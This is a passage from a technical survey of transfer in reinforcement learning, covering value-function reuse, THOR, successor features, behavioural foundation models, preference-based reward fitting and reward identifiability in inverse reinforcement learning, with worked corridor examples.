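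The method still worked when some of what it carried over was wrong. When the researchers mapped the new pass to "hold the ball" instead, training time on the target task after 3,000 source episodes rose only from 9.12 to 10.33 hours. In another test, the keepers passed less accurately on the target task than on the source task, but transfer still cut learning time from 54.15 hours to 24.17. An old Q can therefore be useful even when it is wrong about the effects of some actions.

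Starting from a task with the opposite goal did more harm. In Giveaway, a variant of Keepaway, players lose a point for every moment they keep the ball. After 3,000 episodes of Giveaway, learning Keepaway took 32.94 hours, about two hours longer than learning it from scratch.

Taylor and colleagues also tried freezing the source task's whole Q-function and training a new function to correct it. This took 17.82 hours after 3,000 source episodes, roughly twice as long as copying the weights. They attributed the difference to the missing averaging step. Freezing is still convenient when the two tasks use different kinds of value function, because nothing has to be copied between them.

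### Values based on shared sensors

A hand-written mapping works for only one pair of tasks. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) instead uses values learned from features that all the tasks share. Its example is a robot that looks for a hot object in different buildings. Values attached to locations in one building are useless in the next, but the robot's temperature gauge works the same way in both.

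The agent first learns V on each source task, using any state description that suits the task. It then pairs the value of each visited state with the shared sensor readings there, and fits a function that predicts the value from the readings. On a new task, this portable shaping function can supply starting values or serve as the shaping potential. The tasks must also reward the same things. If a robot in one building looks for hot objects and a robot in another looks for cold ones, a function learned in the first building will assign high values to the wrong states in the second.

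Konidaris and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to steer a rod around obstacles until its tip touched a target. The workspace measured 40 by 40 units and contained five signal beacons, one always at the target. Without practice, agents needed more than 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. Practice on one small workspace, 10 or 15 units wide, cut this to just over 70,000 at most, and practice on six cut it to between 20,000 and 40,000. Practice helped only in the first few attempts. Agents with practice took about as many attempts as agents without it to settle on a good route, apparently because they had to unlearn overly optimistic estimates.

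The researchers then made the signal less reliable only on the new task. Transfer helped as long as the beacon's position depended more on the target than on chance. When the position was entirely random, an agent could take nearly four times as long to first succeed.

In their version of Keepaway, training for 5,000 episodes with three keepers reduced the time needed to learn with four from 5.56 simulated hours to 1.42. But those source episodes took 14.76 hours, and no amount of source training reduced the total time for both tasks. Transfer from three keepers to five did reduce the total, from 7.49 hours without transfer to 5.80 with 1,000 source episodes.

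### Looking a few steps ahead with THOR

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, use an expert's values to shorten the problem. Their method, THOR, looks for behaviour that maximises the reward over the next k steps plus the old value of the state it reaches:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

This is potential-based shaping cut off after k steps. The shaping terms cancel to leave γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀), and the agent cannot change V(s₀). Unlike shaping over a whole episode, this can change which policy is best, because the agent relies on the old V for the value of everything after step k.

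At k = 1 the method becomes AggreVaTe, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2014 that picks the action with the highest r + γV(s′). This rule is optimal if V is the best policy's value function, but an error of up to ε in V can cause a loss on the order of γε/(1−γ).

Sun and colleagues prove this with two rows of states. Each step gives a reward of 0 in the upper row and −1 in the lower row, and the agent chooses its next row at every step. The true values are 0 for the upper row and −1 for the lower, since an agent in the lower row receives −1 once and then moves up. Suppose the old V gives the upper row slightly less than −0.5 and the lower row slightly more. Each value is wrong by about 0.5, but their order is reversed. A one-step agent therefore always chooses the lower row and, with γ = 0.9, loses 0.9/0.1 = 9. This loss is 18 times the error, the maximum under the earlier theorem on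 one-step choices.

An agent that looks two steps ahead accounts for the penalty for entering the lower row on its first step, so it avoids doing so. The old V causes an error only in where the agent plans to finish. If the agent completes each two-step plan before making another, it incurs the penalty on every second step and loses 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3.

The general proof also follows the agent in blocks of k steps. At the end of a block, the old V may overrate the state the agent chose by ε and underrate the best alternative by ε. Discounted to the start of the block, this costs at most 2γᵏε. The same loss can recur in every later block, so the total is at most

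2γᵏε (1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = 2γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ)

Sun and colleagues state the result as being on the order of γᵏε/(1−γᵏ), without the 2. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the numbers are:

| Steps ahead, k | γᵏ/(1−γᵏ) | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.1 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the limit for k = 1 guarantees nothing. Looking five steps ahead limits the loss to less than a third of that maximum.

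An agent that replans after every step has a weaker general guarantee. Planning over the first k − 1 steps shrinks the error to γᵏ⁻¹ε, and the theorem on one-step choices then limits the loss to 2γᵏε/(1−γ), or 11.8 for k = 5. This bound is again a worst case. In the two-row example, such an agent would never enter the lower row.

In practice THOR needs no model of the environment. It runs the current policy, shapes the rewards with the old V, and credits each action only with the shaped rewards of roughly the next k steps. It then makes actions with more credit more likely. Ignoring later rewards removes much of the random variation in the credit, and in the experiments results varied less from run to run.

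Sun and colleagues made their expert by training a policy with TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They recorded its behaviour, fitted V to the recordings by temporal-difference learning, then discarded the policy. They compared their method with TRPO without expert information and with a version of AggreVaTe, running each method 25 times on seven simulated control tasks.

On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link arm and receives no reward until it succeeds, THOR did much better than AggreVaTe when k, the number of steps it looks ahead, was greater than one. With episodes limited to 200 steps, which made a chance success rarer, THOR learned faster than TRPO at every k tested and did best at 50 and 100. On mountain car, AggreVaTe already performed well on average. On four harder tasks with continuous movements, including simulated hopping and swimming robots, AggreVaTe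 learned very little. THOR needed a k of about 20% to 30% of the episode length on these tasks, probably because the demonstrations covered only a small part of the possible states.

Even shaping over the full episode beat plain TRPO on these four tasks, but Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with soft actor-critic. Whether shaping alone helps a neural network seems to depend on the algorithm and the task.

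In all these experiments, the source and target tasks were the same, and no person gave a demonstration. The results show how much an imperfect value function can speed up learning, but not whether it would transfer to a changed task or save human time.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

A short horizon makes learning easier but relies more on the old values. The formula could be used to choose the horizon k from the error ε in those values, but nobody knows ε before solving the target task. The practical options are to try several values of k or to increase k during training.

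Cheng and colleagues do the latter by changing the discount factor. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains with a discount of λγ and receives

r + (1 − λ)γV(s′)

where V is again the old value function. With λ = 0 it looks one step ahead, and with λ = 1 it solves the original problem. In the corridor with λ = 0.5, moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 immediately, and the future adds 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The total is 0.81, the correct value, so a shorter horizon costs nothing when the old values are exact. When they are not, raising λ during training gradually removes their influence.

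Cheng and colleagues tested the method with 30 runs per task. On a reaching task where the agent received −1 at every step until it reached the goal, plain soft actor-critic learned poorly, with or without shaping, while their method learned quickly. Their method also learned faster on four other simulated robots, though the gain was minor on one and the final result may have been worse on another. For the hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95 and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98, so the shorter horizon was part of the reason for the improvement.

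A good expert does not always provide the most useful values. Cheng and colleagues used a chain of ten states where a small nearby reward could draw the agent away from a better one. Values from a policy that moved at random worked well because they rose and fell in the same places as the best policy's values. Values from a short-sighted policy did not work well, even though that policy earned more from the starting state than the random one. Adding the same constant to every value does not affect the method.

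They also identify a condition, which they call improvability, that makes a value function safer to rely on. In every state, at least one action must satisfy

r + γ · (expected V(s′)) ≥ V(s)

In other words, the agent can always do at least as well as the old value. An expert's true V meets this condition on its own task, because following the expert achieves that value. V still meets it in the corridor with swapped buttons. If the buttons fail 5% of the time, V narrowly misses it, because the best available total in cell 3 is 0.8955 and the old value is 0.9.

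Yin and colleagues prove that improvability reduces the possible loss to the order of γᵏε when k is small. For k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying ε falls from 9 to 0.9. They argue that many robots nearly meet this condition when they move from a simulator to the real world. For example, if a real joint has friction that the simulator left out, the motor can push harder to produce the same movement, so the robot can still follow the same useful sequence of states with different actions.

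They tested this on a real robot arm that had to hammer a nail, fit a table leg into a hole, and push a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The value function came from a simulator, where the towel and ball were modelled as pucks. Policies taken directly from the simulator performed poorly. With the simulator's values and a horizon of one or four steps, the robot reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of further training, and 70% at inserting the leg within two hours. It did better than robots that started from copied weights or used shaping with the full horizon. In separate simulated tests, the horizon hardly mattered for walking but made a large difference for fitting a peg into a hole.

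### When this saves an expert's time

All these methods still need a reward on the target task. Yin and colleagues tracked objects by colour or printed markers so that a program could calculate the reward, and they list calculating it from raw images as an unsolved problem. If nobody can write such a program, people must still label behaviour for a reward model. Most of the experiments also measure environment steps or simulated hours, so they provide little evidence about how many hours people must work.

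Reusing a V from an earlier task most clearly reduces the need for human feedback when a program can recognise success but the agent rarely succeeds by chance. People would normally demonstrate the new task to get the agent started, and the old V can make some or all of those demonstrations unnecessary. THOR also shows that an expert can finish work before training begins, because it learns from a fixed set of recordings. Some earlier imitation methods consult the expert while the agent trains.

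Faster learning also saves people time if someone has to be present during training to reset a robot, watch for accidents or rate what it does. Suppose a person makes one comparison for every 1,000 steps and transfer cuts training from a million steps to 300,000. The number of comparisons falls from 1,000 to 300, if 300 are enough to keep the reward model accurate. If the person instead labels a fixed set of clips before training starts, the same speed-up saves no labels.

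The time an expert spent demonstrating the source task matters too. If the old value function already exists because the source task was worth solving, reusing it requires no further demonstrations. If an expert spends two hours demonstrating a source task only to prepare for later tasks, transfer must save more than two hours across those tasks to be worthwhile.

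## Reusing values when only the goal changes

The methods above need an old value function that still ranks states correctly. When the goal changes, the old ranking is wrong even if everything else stays the same. One remedy is to store the outcomes a policy produces separately from how much people value them, so that a new goal changes only the second part.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for tasks that share their states, actions and dynamics. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

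r = φ·w

The features φ are numbers that describe what happened in the step, such as whether the agent picked up a certain kind of object. The weights w are how much each feature is worth, and the dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

### Successor features

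Write φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features at successive steps. Substituting the weighted sum into the definition of Q gives

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the brackets:

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ] · w = ψ(s,a)·w

The list ψ(s,a) contains the policy's successor features, one discounted total for each feature. They obey the same kind of identity as Q:

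ψ(s,a) = expected value of [ φ + γψ(s′,a′) ]

where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. An agent can therefore learn them with ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, using each feature in place of the reward. If a program can compute the features, this takes environment steps but no human labels.

Suppose both ends of the corridor are now terminal and the two features are "entered cell 1" and "entered cell 5". The agent has stored two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. From cell 3, the left-going policy enters cell 1 on its second step, so its successor features are (0.9, 0). The right-going policy's successor features are (0, 0.9). If a person now values cell 1 at 1 and cell 5 at 0.5, the left-going policy is worth 0.9 and the right-going policy is worth 0.45, so the agent goes left without relearning anything.

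The table gives the values for every starting cell, and for a second set of weights.

| Cell | Left-going ψ | Right-going ψ | Values with w = (1, 0.5) | Values with w = (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.81) | left 1, right 0.405 | left 1, right 0.729 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | left 0.9, right 0.45 | left 0.9, right 0.81 |
| 4 | (0.81, 0) | (0, 1) | left 0.81, right 0.5 | left 0.81, right 0.9 |

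### Combining stored policies

With weights (1, 0.9), the agent should go left from cells 2 and 3 but right from cell 4. Neither stored policy does this. Generalised policy improvement produces it by scoring every action under every stored policy and taking the action with the highest score:

choose the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s,a)·w

Here ψᵢ belongs to the i-th stored policy. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. After the chosen action, the agent could continue with the policy that gave the highest score and receive that score. Instead, it chooses again at the next state and switches only if another policy gives a score at least as high.

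They also limit how far the agent can fall short of the new task's best policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · ( φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

The distance ‖w − wⱼ‖ is measured from the new task's weights to the weights for which stored policy j is best, and the minimum selects the closest stored task. φmax is the largest norm of the feature vector at any step, so multiplying it by this distance limits how much one step's reward can differ between the two tasks. The error ε is the largest error in any stored policy's estimated value on the new task. It includes errors in the successor features and in the weights, so it also covers errors caused by noisy human labels. Dividing by 1−γ allows for the same error at every later step.

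The factor of 2 comes from changing the weights twice. If δ is the largest possible difference in one step's reward, switching from the new weights to the stored ones lowers the value of the new task's best policy by at most δ/(1−γ). The stored policy is at least as good as that policy under the stored weights. Switching back to the new weights lowers the stored policy's value by at most another δ/(1−γ).

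Like the earlier bounds, this one is loose. In the corridor with weights (1, 0.5), the nearest stored task has weights (1, 0), which is 0.5 away. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 10, although no return exceeds 1 and the actual loss is zero. The bound is more useful for deciding which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest keeping a new policy only if its task weights are far enough from those already stored.

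In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed four rooms to a goal, collecting or avoiding three kinds of object on the way. The reward for each kind changed at random every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. The method's average return was more than double that of an older method for reusing policies, which roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching four targets and also improved at reaching eight others. A program supplied the rewards in both experiments.

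### Asking people only for the weights

In the four-room task, the agent's position varies continuously, but any goal can be described with four weights, one for each kind of object and one for the destination. People need to supply evidence about only those four numbers rather than the value of each position. The number of weights depends on the number of features and doesn't grow with the number of states.

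Sharing features of the value function does not give the same advantage. In *Learning Shared Representations for Value Functions in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2016) trained agents on 30 goals in a four-room grid, using one set of features to represent all the value functions. The resulting policies were better than those learned separately for each goal from the same small samples. But the weights on such features depend on the dynamics as well as the goal, so a person can't judge them by deciding what is desirable. The features may also suit some goals poorly. When Ferrante and colleagues moved a goal slightly away from a corner, features based on the rooms' layout did worse than features biased towards the old policy, because they could not capture the shape of the value function around the goal.

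Weights on reward features can come from comparisons. Write φ(A) for the total of each feature over clip A. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −w·[φ(A) − φ(B)] ) )

This is logistic regression on the difference between the clips' feature totals. It is easier to fit than a neural reward model because its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

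With weights (1, 0.5), a person should prefer a clip that ends in cell 1 to one that ends in cell 5 about 62% of the time. That percentage determines only the difference between the weights. Weights of (0.25, −0.25) give the same 62% but would make the agent avoid cell 5. Determining each weight also requires the person to compare each ending with a clip in which the agent reaches neither end. With weights (1, 0.5), the formula predicts that the clip ending in cell 1 wins 73% of its comparisons and the clip ending in cell 5 wins 62%.

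A person who never makes mistakes would provide less information about the sizes of the weights. If they always choose cell 1 over cell 5, and cell 5 over neither, the weights could be (1, 0.5) or (1, 0.9), which require different actions in cell 4. Questions about amounts can distinguish the two. For example, if the person prefers five visits to cell 5 over four visits to cell 1, the second weight must be more than 0.8 times the first. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses pairs that differ in at most two features. It uses linear programming to look for weights that satisfy every answer when the labels are error-free, and fits the Bradley–Terry formula when they are noisy. The answers in its experiments came from the true reward or from a language model, so the experiments do not measure how well people would handle such questions.

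Successor features also help when people judge clips by regret. Calculating regret requires the best achievable value under each set of reward weights that the software tries. Solving the task again for every set would be slow, so *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) estimates that value from stored successor features. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) uses successor features to measure uncertainty. It freezes all but the last layer of a reward network, treats that layer's inputs as features, and draws many sets of weights that fit the labels. It calculates a policy's successor features once, then multiplies them by each set of weights to score the policy.

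### Missing features and missing policies

The method can fail if people care about something the features leave out. Suppose cell 2 has a wet floor and entering it gives a reward of −0.8, while the ends are still worth 1 and 0.5. The features record only the ends. If every comparison clip starts in cell 3, each route to cell 1 passes through cell 2 and earns 0.2 in total. The fitted weights will be close to (0.2, 0.5), which predict these comparisons perfectly. But an agent that starts in cell 2 avoids the penalty for entering it, so it should step left for a reward of 1. Under the fitted weights, that move is worth 0.2 and the walk to cell 5 is worth 0.405, so the agent goes right and loses almost 0.6. More comparisons of clips that start in cell 3 would not reveal the error.

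*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the loss bound to rewards that a weighted sum of features can only approximate. It adds a term for the largest gap between the true reward and the weighted sum. In the wet corridor this gap is at least 0.8, because no choice of weights can penalise entering cell 2. A small gap does limited harm, so the features need not be perfect.

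One solution is to learn an extra feature from the comparisons. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) did this for a driving task and predicted people's choices better than with hand-written features alone. The 2018 paper also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features. If people have already trained ten reward models and a new reward is roughly a weighted sum of them, it requires only ten new weights. Each successor feature is then an ordinary Q-value of an old policy under an old reward.

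Even with correct weights, the agent can still choose badly if none of its stored policies does what the new goal requires. Suppose the agent has stored only the right-going policy and the weights are (1, 0.5). In cell 3, pressing right is worth 0.45. Pressing left is worth only 0.36, because the calculation assumes the agent will turn around and go right afterwards. The agent therefore goes right and earns half of what it could. It needs further training on the new task, but the fitted weights can score that training without more labels, as long as the features cover what people care about.

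### Learning features and policies from unlabelled experience

Behavioural foundation models replace hand-written features and a short list of stored policies with neural networks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed environment and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for each of many rewards without further learning.

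Many of these models use forward-backward representations. They start from the discounted number of times a policy can expect to visit each state s′ after taking action a in state s. Two networks approximate this number, apart from a factor for how common s′ is in the training data:

visits to s′ ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′)

F looks forward from the current state and action, and B describes the state the agent may reach. The list z identifies both a task and the policy for it. Multiplying the visits by the reward at each state and adding up gives

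Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z, with z = average of B(s′)r(s′)

To specify a new task, software scores a sample of recorded states, calculates z as an average over them, and gives z to the policy network. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the networks need no separate training objective for the features because they learn from visits to states.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to control a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 29 joints. After training in simulation, the same network could follow a recorded motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward function without retraining. An idealised version, with full information about the robot's state and no variation in the physics, averaged 299 on the reward tasks in simulation. The version built for the real robot scored 222 with varied physics and 207 in a different simulator. Programmers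 wrote the rewards, so the work shows that the policies can be reused but doesn't measure how many human labels a new goal would need.

The usual procedure scores about 50,000 states to find z. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) reduces this number by letting the agent collect its own examples. After each scored step, the method updates its estimate of the weights and the range of weights that could still be right. It then follows the policy with the highest estimated return under any weights in that range. On 12 tasks with three simulated robots, it matched the usual procedure within five episodes, or 5,000 scored steps. At three to five seconds per score, a person would need four to seven hours to score 5,000 steps, compared with 42 to 69 hours for 50,000 states.

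More features can represent more goals, but they also make the weights harder to learn. Rupf and colleagues prove that, if the features can represent the reward, the total loss over n episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to d√n, where d is the number of features. Under this bound, doubling the number of features means that about four times as many episodes are needed to guarantee the same average loss.

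Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, found a more serious problem when the reward does not fit the features. Ordinary regression minimises the average error over all sampled states, so if only a few are near the goal, it may fit the many low-reward states well and predict the goal's reward badly. In a simulated maze, raising the number of features from 50 to 500 without adding reward-labelled states cut the success rate from 74% to 9%. Their correction adjusts the weights so that high-reward states are predicted to have higher rewards than low-reward ones. It succeeded 88% of the time with 50 features and 80% with 500. Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, it raised average success from 40.8% to 44.8% for a forward-backward model and from 32.6% to 45.3% for TD-JEPA. A program, rather than people, supplied all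 the rewards.

### Fitting a foundation model to comparisons

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, fitted z directly to comparisons by averaging B over each clip and using the Bradley–Terry formula to find the z that best predicted the labels. They also tested a version that used the same labels to retrain the networks. The table shows average scores after 2,000 comparisons by a scripted teacher, on tasks where the maximum is 1,000. The baseline is the best average from five methods that learn from comparisons without a behavioural foundation model.

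| Simulated tasks | Best baseline | Fit z only | Fit z and retrain networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point to a target | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Fitting z alone beat the baseline on both robots but did much worse on the point tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak point-task results to training data that rarely covered some areas and to short clips that carried little information. Retraining the networks improved all three averages without further labels but took more computation.

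Cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the four-legged robot's performance by only about 10%. If each comparison takes three to five seconds, that would reduce a person's work from roughly two or three hours to between 10 and 17 minutes. Skipping the separate reward model also helped. The robot scored 847 without one and 714 when the researchers first trained one on the comparisons and used it to guide retraining.

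They also used human labels on simulated manipulation tasks, but only with the version that retrains the networks. On two sets of recordings of a hand turning a pen, this version scored 70 and 89, compared with 76 and 75 for DPPO, which learns a policy directly from preferences. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time, about the same as LiRE (70%), which learns a reward model from ranked lists. The networks had already trained on unlabelled recordings of the same tasks, so these results show that the method can learn from real human judgments, but not that it saves labels across tasks.

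## Learning a reward that still holds when the environment changes

Successor features handle a new goal in an unchanged environment. Sometimes the goal stays the same but the environment changes, as when a robot gets a new arm or a car moves to a city with icier roads. A reward should then be easier to reuse than a value function, because a value function depends on the old dynamics. The reward only has to score outcomes, so the agent can use it to learn new values by practising in the new environment.

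This argument applies to the true reward, but a reward model learned from people may contain information about the old dynamics, and nobody will notice while the model still works on the source task. Suppose we shape the corridor's reward with the best policy's value function V. From cell 3, moving right scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and moving left scores 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Shaping preserves the best policy, so an agent trained on these scores still walks to cell 5.

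If someone then swaps the buttons, so that pressing right moves the agent left, the result depends on whether the model scores moves between cells or button presses. A model that scores moves still gives 0 for going from cell 3 to cell 4, so the agent only has to learn which button makes that move. A model that scores button presses still gives 0 for right and −0.171 for left, so the agent presses right until it reaches the wall and stays there, getting the highest possible score on every step.

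### What one expert reveals

Most theory on this problem assumes an expert who usually chooses the best action but sometimes chooses a worse one. If λ measures how random the expert is, the probability of each action is

π(a|s) = exp( A(s,a) / λ )

With λ = 0.1 and two actions, the expert picks an action that is 0.171 worse than the other about 15% of the time. V and Q here include a small bonus for varied behaviour, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. An observer with enough demonstrations can therefore calculate each action's advantage as λ log π(a|s).

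The advantage is all that the observer can calculate. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any function v of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v(s′))

makes the observed behaviour optimal and has v as its value function. Setting v to the true value function gives the true reward. Setting v to zero gives the advantage. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly, and they differ only by shaping.

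Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has four cells with two buttons each, so the reward has eight numbers. The expert's behaviour provides only four independent probabilities, one per cell. The four missing numbers are the values of the cells, and more demonstrations in the same corridor cannot determine them.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions. It also accounts for states the expert never visits, where the reward could be anything. An expert who always chooses the best action reveals even less about the reward, because the demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much.

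### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Human comparisons can lead to the same confusion. People seem to judge clips by regret, but the usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that they add up rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people do judge by regret, the scores that best explain their labels are advantages, because a clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The software then uses these advantages as rewards.

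This does little harm on the source task. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage, so an agent collects the most by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. The scores also speed up learning, because they are the true reward shaped with the optimal value function. In 100 simulated grids, Q-learning learned faster from scores fitted to 100,000 scripted labels than from the true reward. The Q-learning was not really necessary, since an agent can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

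Problems arise when the scores are slightly off, which can easily happen because preference labels do not determine a reward's zero point. Suppose the fitted scores in the corridor are all 0.12 too high. Pressing right from cell 4 then earns 0.12 and ends the episode, while moving back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever earns a discounted total of 0.2, so the agent never finishes.

Knox and colleagues compared using the scores as a reward for training with using them directly to choose the best action. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which use did better from whether any loop back to the same state earned a positive total. If one did, the agent trained on the scores avoided ending the episode, and if none did, it ended the episode even when it should have continued. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with no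 reward for the extra steps, moved the scores closer to the right level but did not fully correct them.

A change in dynamics creates a larger problem, because the learned advantages reflect the actions' effects under the old dynamics. Language models largely avoid this problem, since adding a word to a text has the same effect in every task. One remedy is to fit the reward through the regret formula, so that the software calculates the effect of the dynamics separately. But the software must then re-estimate the best policy's advantages every time the reward changes during training, which is difficult on complex tasks.

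Asking people to compare complete attempts from the same starting point is simpler. If the dynamics are deterministic, judging these attempts by regret or by total reward gives the same preferences. We still cannot rule out shaping from the labels, because shaping does not change how the attempts rank.

### Scoring states instead of actions

Limiting what the reward model can read is another way to keep the old dynamics out of it. A model that sees only the state cannot attach a score to a button. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in a method called AIRL. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent trains to make its moves look like the expert's. The classifier scores each move with

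g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The user keeps the function g as the reward to transfer and discards h, which captures any reward shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues first tested this on small random environments with 16 states. A learned reward that depended on both state and action was a shaped advantage, and under new dynamics it produced a policy only slightly better than random. A state-only reward worked as well as the true one. They then moved the walls of a simulated maze. Only the agent with AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while the others tried to follow the old route, now blocked.

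The hardest test disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the expert. The experts in all these tests were trained policies, not people.

A state-only model cannot represent a preference about actions, such as using little force. Even when the environment did not change, the restriction lowered one simulated running robot's score from 1,839 to 892. Fu and colleagues also state that a reward must be state-only to work under all dynamics. This is true of rewards assigned to states and actions, but the shaped corridor shows an exception for models that also take the next state as input, because rewards assigned to moves between cells still work after the swap.

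The guarantee for state-only rewards holds only if a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The corridor meets this condition because its wall lets the agent stay in cell 1. The agent can also move from cell 1 to cell 2, so the two cells are linked, and this connects the odd cells to the even ones.

If both buttons in cell 1 moved the agent to cell 2, the agent would alternate between odd and even cells at every step. A penalty of 1 in the even cells and a bonus of 0.9 in the odd cells would then cancel out along any route, and no demonstration could rule them out. If the wall were restored in the target task, an agent trained on a reward that included them could stay in cell 1 and collect 0.9 on every step.

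### Two experts in different environments

If the reward has to depend on actions, demonstrations from a second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose two experts pursue the same reward under different dynamics. Each one's behaviour gives a formula for the reward with an unknown value function, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ · (expected v₁(s′)) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ · (expected v₂(s′))

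Each expectation uses that expert's own dynamics. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| equations and 2|S| unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one unknown always remains. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. This rank condition depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so someone who knows those can check it before collecting demonstrations.

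To apply the condition to the corridor, suppose the agent is rewarded for being in cell 5 and stays there once it arrives. Nine of the ten equations must be independent, and the original corridor and the one with swapped buttons together meet this requirement. A reward that favoured the right button would fit the first expert but not the second. Only a reward for reaching cell 5 explains both.

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors, so that one is more patient than the other. The corridor passes this version of the test too, but few people could state their own discount factor.

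Some rewards cannot be identified from demonstrations, however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes by itself, such as the weather or a stock price. For example, an outdoor robot cannot affect the weather, so nobody can tell from demonstrations whether its owner also values sunshine. This uncertainty does no harm as long as the robot has no influence over the variable. They therefore also give a weaker condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces the best policy in a particular third environment, even if the reward itself remains uncertain.

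### When two environments are almost the same

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes exact knowledge of each expert's policy. Real demonstrations provide only an estimate of that policy, so two environments that barely meet the condition are little better than one.

The corridor whose buttons fail 5% of the time is an example of this. Together with the original corridor, it passes the test. But a reward shaped with any potential with values up to 1, so that it still fits the first expert perfectly, can miss a perfect fit to the second by as little as 0.005 per step. Detecting so small a difference would take a very large number of demonstrations.

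*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces exact recovery of the reward with the more realistic goal of ε-transferability. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in every one of them, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is within ε of optimal under the true reward.

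They use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly an almost perfect fit can transfer. State 1 earns a reward of 1, and state 0 earns nothing. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with 75% probability whatever the expert does. In the second expert's environment, that probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. Since their choices hardly matter, both experts act almost at random.

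If the sign of the reward is reversed, so that state 1 earns −1, random behaviour is still optimal in the first environment and nearly optimal in the second. The reversed reward therefore fits both experts almost perfectly, and the pair of environments also passes the rank condition. But in a third environment, where actions control the state, an agent trained on the reversed reward prefers the wrong state and loses about 4.8, where the maximum possible reward is 10.

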